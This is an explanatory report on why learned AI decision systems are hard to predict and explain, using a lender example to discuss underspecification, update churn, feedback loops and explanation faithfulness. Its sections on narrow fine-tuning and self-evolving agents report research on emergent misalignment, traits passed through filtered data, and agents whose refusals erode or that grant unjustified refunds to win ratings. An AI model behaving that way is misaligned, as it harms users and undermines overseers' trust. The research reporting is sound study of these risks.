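# Designing adaptive AI decision systems to stay predictable and explainable

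## What adaptive decision systems are, and what predicting and explaining them means

An adaptive decision system is a computer system that makes or recommends decisions using a rule learned from data. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, and hospitals use them to sort patients by urgency. The older alternative is a rule that a person writes and that changes only when someone edits it. A learned rule can capture patterns that no expert thought to write down, but nobody has stated the rule itself in words. If the system keeps learning, its rule may also change from month to month. People who rely on the system or are affected by its decisions then want to know what it will decide and why it made the decisions it did.

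### Written rules and learned rules

A lender might decide on personal loans from three facts about each applicant: income, existing debt, and years in the present job. In the written version of the system, a credit manager sets the conditions for approval and a programmer types them into the software. The lender approves anyone whose income exceeds a certain sum, whose debt is below a certain share of that income, and who has held the job for at least two years. Anyone who can read these conditions can work out the answer for a given applicant by hand before the software runs.

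*Definitions*, a guidance page from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes the "expert systems" that engineers once built from large numbers of rules taken from specialists. These systems tended to become more accurate as their builders added rules, but they were expensive to extend and maintain, and they often handled complex situations badly because their rules were too rigid. Cummings (2026) reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems is still rules-based, although military developers are working hard to bring in neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data.

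In the learned version, nobody sets the conditions. The lender gathers its past loans. For each one, it has the same three facts, called features, and a label, which is the correct answer attached to a training example. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large neural network has billions of them, but a simple model for this lender might have only four: one for each feature, to set how heavily income, debt or years in the job counts, and one as a starting point.

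Training sets the model's parameters. In a common form, a program feeds the model the features of some past loans, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on those loans. It goes through the file repeatedly until the errors stop shrinking. This is supervised learning, the most widely used kind of machine learning according to the ICO. Retraining repeats the procedure on newer data, which produces new parameter values and possibly a different rule.

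The trained model produces a prediction, for instance that this applicant will not default. The ICO's guidance distinguishes this output from the decision that follows from it. A loan officer may weigh the prediction together with other information, or the software may act on it without human review. Either way, the lender has to choose how much risk of default to accept. A person usually sets that cut-off by hand, so a learned system can also contain a rule written by a person. The lender in this example retrains the model every month, adding the loans whose outcomes have become known since the last retraining.

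### Frozen, retrained and continually learning systems

If the lender had trained its model once and stopped, it would have a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change after release. "Adaptive" is an odd word for a frozen model, but the model's rule still came from data and not from a programmer, and much of the difficulty of predicting and explaining it starts there. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which examines the burden of proof in claims over harm from AI, treats unpredictability as intrinsic to frozen systems too, although people often associate it with systems that go on learning.

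Monthly retraining produces a series of frozen models. Throughout March, the same application gets the same answer. On April 1, the lender switches to a new model, which may refuse an applicant the old one would have approved the day before, even if her income, debt and job haven't changed. Between training and release, the lender can run both models on the same applications and reject the new one if it dislikes the differences, but the schedule doesn't require it to.

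Continual learning removes that pause because the system keeps learning during use, without separate approval for each change. If the lender's system worked this way, every missed payment would shift its parameters slightly on the day it was reported, and two identical applicants could be judged by different rules on the same afternoon. A test report would describe a version of the system that was no longer in use.

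Systems built on language models can also change their behaviour without any change to their parameters. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file store or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Some agents save notes from one session, and the surrounding software adds those notes to the model's input in later sessions. The agent's behaviour then changes because its input has changed. For example, if the lender used an agent to check payslips, the agent might respond to one forgery by storing a note to distrust payslips from that employer. Every later applicant from that employer would then face a stricter check.

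*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally distinguishes systems whose behaviour can be forecast one request at a time from those whose past interactions matter. A language model with a fixed context and no memory between requests is of the first kind. For the second kind, a forecaster may need the whole sequence of earlier interactions. Recurrent models, an older design, raise a related problem on a smaller scale because their output depends on an internal state as well as the input. Freezing an agent's model therefore does little to make its behaviour predictable unless someone also controls its memory.

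### "Adaptivity" in the UK white paper of March 2023

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) defines AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, which the government believed called for a special regulatory response. The government defined AI this way because it found no general definition that was widely accepted. The paper's principles had no statutory force at the time, and the Conservative government that published it left office in 2024.

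They argued that adaptivity can make it difficult to explain "the intent or logic of the system's outcomes" for two reasons. AI systems are trained "once or continually" and work by inferring patterns in data that people often cannot easily discern. Through training, the systems also often develop forms of inference that their programmers did not envision. They linked autonomy, the capacity of some systems to decide without a person's express intent or continuing control, to the difficulty of assigning responsibility. They raised problems with prediction and control only when discussing the two characteristics in combination.

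The phrase "once or continually" covers both the frozen loan model and the one that keeps learning, so the difficulty of explaining a system begins with learning itself, whether or not the learning continues. This seems right, though the white paper supports it with illustrations rather than measurements. One illustration is a customer-service chatbot that learns from a huge body of ordinary speech and may then become more personal as it "learns from each new experience", which conflates two quite different kinds of change. The link between prediction and autonomy is less convincing, because a loan officer who signs every decision herself leaves the model no autonomy but may still be unable to predict its output for the next applicant.

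### Who predicts, and what

Predictability is how well a given person or method can forecast what the system will decide. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, frame it as the question "what will an AI system do?" and apply it to both correct and incorrect outcomes. They consider an outcome predictable if someone could have foreseen it at the time of deployment, whether or not it follows logically from how the system works.

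The words "given person or method" matter in the definition, because a pattern that escapes one observer may be plain to another with more data or more time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into a formula. In its simple, memoryless form the unpredictability of a system is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \,\right]$$

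Here $i$ is the case, $s$ the system and $u$ the user. $V$ is the outcome to be forecast, and $v$ is what happens. The forecaster $\hat p$ comes from $\mathcal{F}_b$, the family of forecasters possible with a budget $b$ of data, computing power or time, and $S$ is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best forecaster in the family. A larger budget can reduce it even if the system doesn't change, but some may remain whatever the budget. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows this has an average penalty of 0.21 on the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

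In the paper, $V$ stands for validity, meaning whether the result was correct or safe, and not for the decision itself. The loan officer may want to know both whether the model will approve the next applicant and whether it will be wrong about him. The same formula works for decisions if $V$ stands for the decision instead. The forecaster can be a person, the system itself reporting its own confidence, or a second model that engineers train on records of where the first one succeeded and failed.

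We can't answer either question from a system's average performance. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5% over routes that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. For one system, how winding the route is predicts nearly all of its performance, and for another, how foggy it is does. Predicting the performance of two others requires both facts. The last two show no pattern that a simple forecaster could use, and a passenger about to set out would learn almost nothing from the 62.5%. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, similarly distinguishes a weapon's reliability, which measures how often it fails, from its predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

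A predictable system is not necessarily a good one. A model that declined every applicant would be useless to the lender, but it would get the best possible score under the formula because its decisions would be perfectly predictable. The paper therefore looks for a balance between predictability and good results. It also accepts that a system with known weaknesses can be worth using if people can tell beforehand where it will fail and avoid using it in those cases.

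### Technical and operational predictability

Debates about autonomous weapons have produced some of the most careful work on predictability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system does its task as well in use as it did in testing, in earlier uses or on its training data. Operational predictability concerns how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions once it is operating in a real environment.

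For the lender, the technical question is whether the system's error rate in April will match its error rate in testing. The operational question is what the system will do with next week's applicants. Answering one does not answer the other, because the error rate may hold steady even when nobody can predict whom the system will refuse next. The error rate may also change after deployment. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field exactly as they did in development.

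*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of this research, adds that predictability and understandability depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system, and that neither is static or universally measurable. The same software is therefore more predictable to the lender's data scientist than to a newly hired branch clerk.

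### Explaining to whom, and for what

Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for a decision in terms that its audience understands. The UK government white paper defines it by what "relevant parties" can access, interpret and understand, and states that consumers, users and regulators need different information. An applicant the lender has refused wants to know what counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake or pay down a debt. An engineer investigating a fault wants to know which parameter or batch of old loans produced the refusal. A full list of parameter values might help the engineer but would be useless to the applicant.

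Explanation and prediction also differ in timing. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* discusses a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel, and argues that whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. That ranking suits a firm deciding where to send its robots, but it suits the refused applicant less well, because even a refusal that everyone expected may rest on a reason she is entitled to dispute.

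### When one comes without the other

Predictability and explainability are separate properties, so engineers work on them by different means. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems. It calls for extensive testing across many scenarios to address the first, and suggests using models that people can read or explanations computed afterwards to address the second.

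An opaque system can be predictable in aggregate. If the lender runs a large neural network on tens of thousands of recent applications and counts the approvals, it can estimate fairly closely what share of next month's applicants the network will approve, as long as they resemble the recent ones. It can do this without knowing why the network refused a particular applicant. Game-playing programs are a starker example. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero did not know which move their systems would make at each turn. Yet anyone who had watched such a program beat strong players could reasonably expect it to win.

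A rule that anyone can read may still produce results that people do not expect. Suppose the lender goes back to the credit manager's written conditions, and the credit agencies that supply the debt figures then start counting instalment purchases. The rule has not changed, but refusals rise, mostly among younger applicants who buy phones and furniture in instalments. The manager can explain each refusal by pointing to the condition on debt, and given the new figures she could have worked out each one by hand. She did not predict the rise because she had no forecast of those figures.

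## Why a learning system's decisions become hard to predict

A learned rule can produce a decision that surprises even someone who has all of the applicant's figures, for five main reasons. The training data do not fully determine the rule, so part of it is left to chance. Updates that correct errors also change some other decisions. Applicants and the records about them change, partly in response to the system. Further training on a narrow subject can alter behaviour on other subjects. Finally, agents can rewrite their own notes, tools and procedures. Freezing a model's parameters does not remove the effect of chance on the rule or stop applicants and their records from changing.

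### Equal test scores, different rules

Training fits a function to a limited number of examples, and the function's output can be hard to predict where examples are sparse. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the true relationship is the parabola $y = x^2$. The learning program is given only eleven points, some of them slightly off the parabola because of measurement error. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the parabola well. Between two points that are far apart, the data don't constrain the curve, and it drifts away from the parabola. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly in the gap. The fitted function still returns an answer there, with no sign that it is a guess unless engineers add a separate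 measure of uncertainty.

The lender's file of past loans has gaps of the same kind. It might contain thousands of people with average incomes and long-held jobs, but hardly anyone with a very high income who started work last month. One model could approve such people because of their income, while another could refuse them because of their short employment. Both would score the same in testing, because engineers usually test a model on examples held back from the same file, which include hardly any new high earners either. The difference would appear if the lender began advertising to newly qualified doctors.

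Engineers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models the lender gets may depend on the random seed, a number that isn't part of its credit policy but sets details such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Yet two of these classifiers typically gave different answers for 16% of the standard test images, and for 51% of images that differed systematically from the training data.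 Some of this disagreement doesn't affect the number of errors, because two classifiers with many categories to choose from can mislabel the same image differently. Lenders' models have less room to disagree because they choose between only two answers.

The same group found the problem in models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Models that performed alike on pictures from familiar cameras differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital with such a camera could not have used the test scores to choose between the models.

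Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. In medical imaging, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that the probability of a false claim to outperform earlier methods exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of papers on segmentation (outlining structures in an image). Their estimate left out the variation caused by random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for this variation, using magnitudes from earlier reproducibility studies. In its simulations, including the term raised the evidence needed to claim an improvement. The work is preliminary, but the reasoning is hard to fault. If two training runs of one method can differ significantly, a significant difference between two methods may be due only to chance variation between runs.

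### Decisions that flip after an update

When a lender retrains its model every month, some of its decisions can change by chance each time. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues defined the churn between two models as the share of cases on which they decide differently. They also showed that an improvement in accuracy indicates little about churn.

Suppose the lender's old model errs on 10% of applications and the new one on 9%. An error here means approving someone who would default or refusing someone who would repay. With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are their error rates and $q$ is the share of applications on which both err, the churn is

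$$C = (e_A - q) + (e_B - q) = e_A + e_B - 2q$$

The overlap $q$ cannot exceed 9%, the smaller of the two error rates. At 9%, the new model makes only mistakes that the old one also made, and churn is 10% + 9% − 18% = 1%. If the models share no mistakes, $q$ is zero and churn is 19%.

For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, full overlap means that 100 applicants get a different answer, and every change is a correction. With no overlap, 1,900 do, and 900 of those changes are new mistakes. If the two models' mistakes were statistically independent, $q$ would be 0.9% and churn would be 17.2%, or 1,720 applicants. The lender would see the same one-point improvement in all three cases, because the error rates determine the difference between corrections and new mistakes but not their total.

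The updates that Cormier and colleagues tested seem to have caused much less churn than the maximum possible. They tested three learning algorithms on each of three public datasets, and the second version of each model had 25% more training examples than the first and three to seven additional features. Without any attempt to limit churn, these nine updates produced between 95 and 171 corrections for every 100 new mistakes. In one of them, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, with 170 corrections per 100 new mistakes. This implies that about 1.2% of the decisions on test cases improved and about 0.7% got worse. Churn was therefore close to 2%, much nearer the minimum of 0.5% than the maximum of 10.3%, but more than a third of the changed decisions were changes for the worse.

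Churn also affects how soon the lender can tell whether an update was an improvement. Cormier and colleagues calculate that in the 1% case, checking ten changed decisions would be enough to show statistically that the new model is better. In the 19% case, a changed decision has only a 10 in 19 chance of being a correction, and the lender would have to check almost 1,000 of them. Each check means waiting to see whether a borrower repays, and the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender can still measure churn before the switch by running both models on the same applications, which doesn't require knowing who repaid.

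Churn can occur without new data. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes how retraining a neural network on the same data can give similar accuracy but different individual predictions. The paper also proves that two models are less likely to disagree about a case when they are more confident about it. At the lender, an update is therefore most likely to change decisions for applicants near the cut-off. Many causes of churn also help neural networks perform well, so engineers cannot simply remove them, but they can train a new model to stay closer to the old one.

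*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) connects churn to underspecification. It treats all the models whose performance is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best, known as the $\epsilon$-Rashomon set, as possible replacements for the model in use. The amount of conflict among these models' predictions gives an estimate of the churn to expect from an update. A lender could therefore estimate churn before training its next model, though an average over possible replacements may differ from the churn caused by the model it releases.

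### A changing world, and a system that changes it

A model's test results apply only while new cases resemble the old ones. Engineers call a loss of this resemblance distribution shift. In lending, $p(x)$ describes how common each kind of applicant is, and $p(y \mid x)$ how likely an applicant of that kind is to default. If a large local employer closes, $p(x)$ may change because more people apply with heavy debts, and $p(y \mid x)$ may change because people with a given debt now find it harder to repay. A frozen model would keep applying its old rule despite either change.

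Recorded debts can also rise when nobody has borrowed more, for instance if a software fault counts some loans twice. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's features. The lender would see the same rise in average debt either way. After the closure, a higher refusal rate may be correct because many applicants are worse risks. If the rise comes from double counting, applicants are as creditworthy as before, and the lender is refusing some of them by mistake.

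Defaults would eventually reveal the difference, but they take months or years to appear, so many operators monitor the input data instead. Leest and colleagues point out that a shift in the inputs does not show what has happened to the model's performance. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on a baseline dataset with known labels and measures the effect there. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally improved estimates of current performance and of what a repair would gain. Because the faults were simulated, the experiments do not show how well the method handles faults that nobody anticipated.

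Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its model refuses almost everyone with less than a year in their job, the next training file will contain hardly any such borrowers, and the new model will have little evidence to correct the old one's estimate of their risk. Monthly retraining is meant to keep the model up to date, but here it will preserve any error in that estimate.

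Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it forecasts. If the lender charges higher interest to people it considers risky, the higher payments may themselves push some of them into default. Retraining then becomes a sequence in which each model affects the data for the next:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\,\ell(z;\theta)\,\right]$$

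Here $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters in month $t$, $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of cases that arises while that model is in use, and $\ell$ is the penalty on errors. Ordinary supervised learning treats $D$ as fixed. In a performative setting, the lender would also have to know how borrowers respond to this month's model to forecast next month's. The sequence may settle on a model that the resulting data keep confirming, but that model can still be bad for the borrowers who are charged higher interest rates.

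Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied a feedback loop in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record crimes in the places they patrol, so the suggestions affect later records. As a simplified example, suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records start with 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. If the department sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and officers there record another 100 incidents, the totals become 160 and 40. The first district's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 80% without any difference in actual crime. Reports from residents of the other district would weaken the effect. Without them, anyone who checked the software against the new records would conclude that it had been right.

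### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a particular job through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can unexpectedly change the model's behavior outside the subject of those examples, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

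The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, some calling for AI to enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

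In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the examples matters as well as their content. This makes the effect hard to predict, because someone who inspected only the code could not have told which of the two insecure-code datasets was harmful.

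Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, dangerous sports recommendations and risky financial advice, at rates of up to 40%. A lender that fine-tuned an assistant on poor advice from its old customer emails would have reason to worry about the financial result. However, most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic, and in one study that used incorrect material written by people, the misalignment came with considerable incoherence. In other experiments that mixed good and bad examples, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, so a few bad emails in a large file would probably not be enough to cause it.

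Filtering the training data may not remove the danger. Betley and colleagues induced misalignment by training on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* removed such numbers, along with 34 other prohibited numbers, from a misaligned model's output. Training on the remaining numbers could still cause misalignment, even though a reviewer reading them would have found nothing objectionable.

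One proposed explanation is that a shared internal feature drives many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training a model on insecure code strengthens them all. Researchers have found a "toxic persona" feature that grows stronger during such training, and others have raised or lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting related patterns of internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises this work for relying on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations. It instead examines how similar the relevant data are in the original model's representations. If insecure code already resembles other harmful material there, the spread of the behaviour should be less surprising. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes why narrow training generalises so broadly as an open question.

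*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that these rates change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that they do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20% figure is therefore best read as a result for eight selected questions and one scoring method. The contrast with the control models is more reliable, because the same kind of scoring found no similar behaviour in them.

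### Agents that change in use

Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used generative AI system that keeps learning after release. Agents built on generative AI systems can still change from one task to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) study agents that use feedback from completed tasks to revise their underlying model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which they carry out steps). They call harmful, unintended results of this process misevolution.

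In one experiment, a coding agent worked on a standard collection of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had found useful. Its language model's parameters did not change. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of requests in a test of harmful code generation. With the summaries in its input, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or given it harmful examples. A safety test at release would have given people good reason to expect the agent to refuse such requests, but ordinary work then changed its behaviour.

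Such a change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60 and then deteriorated sharply. The logs record that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From this, it adopted the rule of thumb that refunds earn high ratings. This is a small-scale version of the lender's feedback problem. One simulation with ten queries per test cannot show how often such collapses happen, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

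The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had succeeded before, even though it went against the interests of users or others. Without the histories, none of the models did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, the result measures how susceptible the models are to misleading experience, but not how much of it an agent would collect in ordinary use.

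When agents changed their own model through self-training, their scores on a safety test given every ten steps fell more gradually over 200 training steps. Someone watching the scores could have extrapolated the decline, which was impossible with the refund agent. Other tests by the team showed that such training could reduce safety even without harmful data.

The effects of changing a workflow can be hard to foresee by inspecting the change. An optimisation program spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved coding problems. The resulting procedure generated three independent answers and selected one. Although this looks harmless, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the more detailed answer was often the more dangerous one.

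A tool that an agent builds for one task can make its work on a later task unsafe. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first had a harmless reason to build a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar but riskier task, such as unpacking an archive that contained a malicious file path. On average across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In some cases the tool was insecure from the start, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. This experiment had no earlier baseline, so it is weaker evidence of drift than the memory and workflow results.

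Shao and colleagues suspect that the agents rely too heavily on past experience. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. This partly supports their explanation, but the increase made up for less than half of the earlier drop.

### Forecasts that still work

Underspecification affects forecasts of averages much less than forecasts of single decisions. Anyone who had seen the accuracy of a few of the 50 image classifiers could have forecast the accuracy of the rest to within a few tenths of a percentage point, without knowing which images each would get wrong. D'Amour and colleagues also found that results on tests with unfamiliar input improved with the scale of training, so even performance on unfamiliar input can follow a trend. Forecasts of averages can still fail if a large employer closes,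 in the lender's case, or if an agent revises its memory.

An average can also mislead someone who applies it to the wrong unit. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that judges 95% of images correctly. Some items require up to 30 images. If errors on different images are independent, the chance of at least one error on an item with 30 images is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%. The 95% figure is accurate for images, but a factory manager who expected it to hold for items would greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

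People who know how a system learned can sometimes predict the kind of mistake it will make. Stadelmann and colleagues gave a language model a riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The question stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was his mother. The model's training text contained many copies of a well-known version of the riddle in which the mother is the right answer, because that version appears all over the web. Someone familiar with that text might have expected the mistake, which looks absurd without that knowledge.

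Single decisions also differ in how uncertain they are. The lender can identify applicants far from its cut-off, whose answers an update is unlikely to change, and engineers can train a separate program to forecast where a model will succeed. There are hints that emergent misalignment is also partly predictable for individual questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity in response to the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From this they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They describe the overall correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning only as a potential signal. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which a lender that rents its model would not normally have.

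## Why explanations of a learning system fail or go out of date

When a lender refuses an applicant, she may ask why, and what she could change before applying again. The explanation can be wrong from the start if the method that produced it measured something other than what drove the decision. Even a correct explanation can be useless a year later because the lender has retrained its model or her circumstances have changed.

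### Two tests of an explanation

The lender's four-parameter model needs almost no separate explanation, since anyone can read off how heavily each fact counts. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so engineers use post-hoc methods, which compute an explanation after training. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision. People should then be able to use it to predict correctly how changing a factor it names would affect the decision.

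Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's input or internal activity. If $\hat\Delta$ is the change in output that the explanation implies, and $\Delta$ is the change that engineers observe when they run the model on the altered case, agreement requires

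$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a chosen tolerance. Validity means that the model's training covered altered cases of this kind. Without it, the model's response is only a guess about unfamiliar input.

Suppose an explanation attributes 5 points of an applicant's lost score to her debt. This implies that her score would rise by 5 points if she owed nothing. The lender can check this by setting her debt to zero and running the model again. If her score rises by only 2 points, the explanation is off by 3. The test is fair if the training data included many similar applicants without debt. If it included none, the 2-point rise would be weak evidence of how the model treats debt in ordinary cases.

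Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which offers its own language model as an alternative to post-hoc explanation, so they have an interest in finding fault with the usual methods. But much of their evidence comes from other research groups, and they accept that each method can succeed in principle. They object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing in it makes the explanations correct.

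### What the usual methods measure

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to detect a property of the input from a finished model's internal activity. At the lender, a probe might predict from a neural network's activity whether an applicant is under 30, because age is related to years in the job. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Madsen and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which probes detected features that the model encoded but did not use. Other researchers got high accuracy from probes on randomised representations, so high accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned.

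Gradient scores measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly, but people usually want to know about larger changes. Suppose a network subtracts half a point from an applicant's score for each £1,000 of debt, but counts only the first £8,000. If she owes £10,000, a slightly smaller debt wouldn't change her score, so the gradient score for debt is zero, and an explanation based on it would wrongly imply that debt doesn't matter. Cutting her debt to £4,000 would reduce the penalty from 4 points to 2.

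Removal methods make larger changes. They replace an input with a reference value, such as zero or a random value, and record how much the output changes. SHAP, a widely used method of this type, averages the effect over many combinations of the other inputs. But the altered case may be unlike anything in the training data. If the lender sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves her with twelve years in her present job, the training data probably contains no one like her. The change in score may then reflect a gap in the data rather than how the model normally uses income.

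A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then examine the features and name them, and have found, for example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. But the autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity, and the features that do this well may not be the units the model uses to compute its answer. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with different random seeds produced different features. In the same study, random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests, including one that edits features to change the model's output.

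The two conditions, agreement and validity, are more useful as tests of a particular explanation of a particular model than as verdicts on whole methods. Madsen and colleagues classify probes, gradients and sparse autoencoders as failing on agreement, and removal methods as failing on validity, but this does not hold for every use. In the lender's four-parameter model, the effect of debt is the same at every level, so a gradient score exactly predicts the effect of a change in debt of any size. Engineers can also edit an autoencoder's feature and check whether the model's output changes as expected. A lender that rents its model can still run the tests for changes to the input, though not for changes to internal activity.

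### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model the lender uses. Training does not determine a single model, so another equally accurate one may reach the same decision for different reasons. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make conflicting predictions, from explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of the same case appear equally plausible.

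The second can occur without the first. Suppose that in the lender's file, every extra £1,000 of income goes with £2,000 less debt. Applicants with £28,000 owe £10,000, those with £29,000 owe £8,000, and so on until the debt reaches zero. In thousands of pounds, three models could have learned these rules:

- approve if income minus half of debt is at least 25;
- approve if income is at least 29;
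- approve if debt is at most 8.

The three rules make the same decision about every applicant in the file, so no test on that file can show the lender which rule's explanation to trust. An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 fails all three. Under the second rule, the reason is that her income is £1,000 too low, and her debt is irrelevant. The third rule ignores her income and rejects her because her debt is £2,000 too high. Each explanation is faithful to its own rule. But if she acts on the third explanation and cuts her debt to 8, she still fails the first rule, with a score of 24, and the second.

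Real features are rarely so closely related, but the problem also occurs in practice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, reports that equally good models often assign conflicting importance to the same features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes how this makes it hard to identify the features that matter most for a task. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against treating a model's explanation as a finding about the world, since even a highly accurate model may not reflect the relationships that produced the data. These works are independent of Guide Labs' product and support Madsen and colleagues' claim that conflicting explanations are common.

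A faithful explanation of the model in use is still useful to the refused applicant, because that model produced the decision. It is less useful if she plans to act on it and a different model will assess her next application.

### Advice that retraining invalidates

Advice to an applicant usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Researchers call the resulting advice algorithmic recourse. If $x$ is the applicant's present record and $c$ measures the effort of changing it, the method looks for

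$$x' = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad M(x') = \text{approve}$$

where $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{A}$ contains only changes she could actually make.

Suppose the lender uses the first of the three rules, which requires income minus 0.5 times debt to reach 25. The applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 scores 28 − 5 = 23. She can't easily raise her income, so the lender tells her to cut her debt to 6, which would give 28 − 3 = 25. She spends a year paying off £4,000. Meanwhile the lender retrains its model, and the weight on debt rises from 0.5 to 0.7. When she reapplies, she scores 28 − 4.2 = 23.8, and the lender refuses her again. She would now have to cut her debt to about £4,285.

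The figure the lender gave her no longer applies, even though she reached it. The original explanation still accurately describes the original decision, and debt still counts against her. Reducing her debt also helped, since the new model would have scored her only 21 with the old debt.

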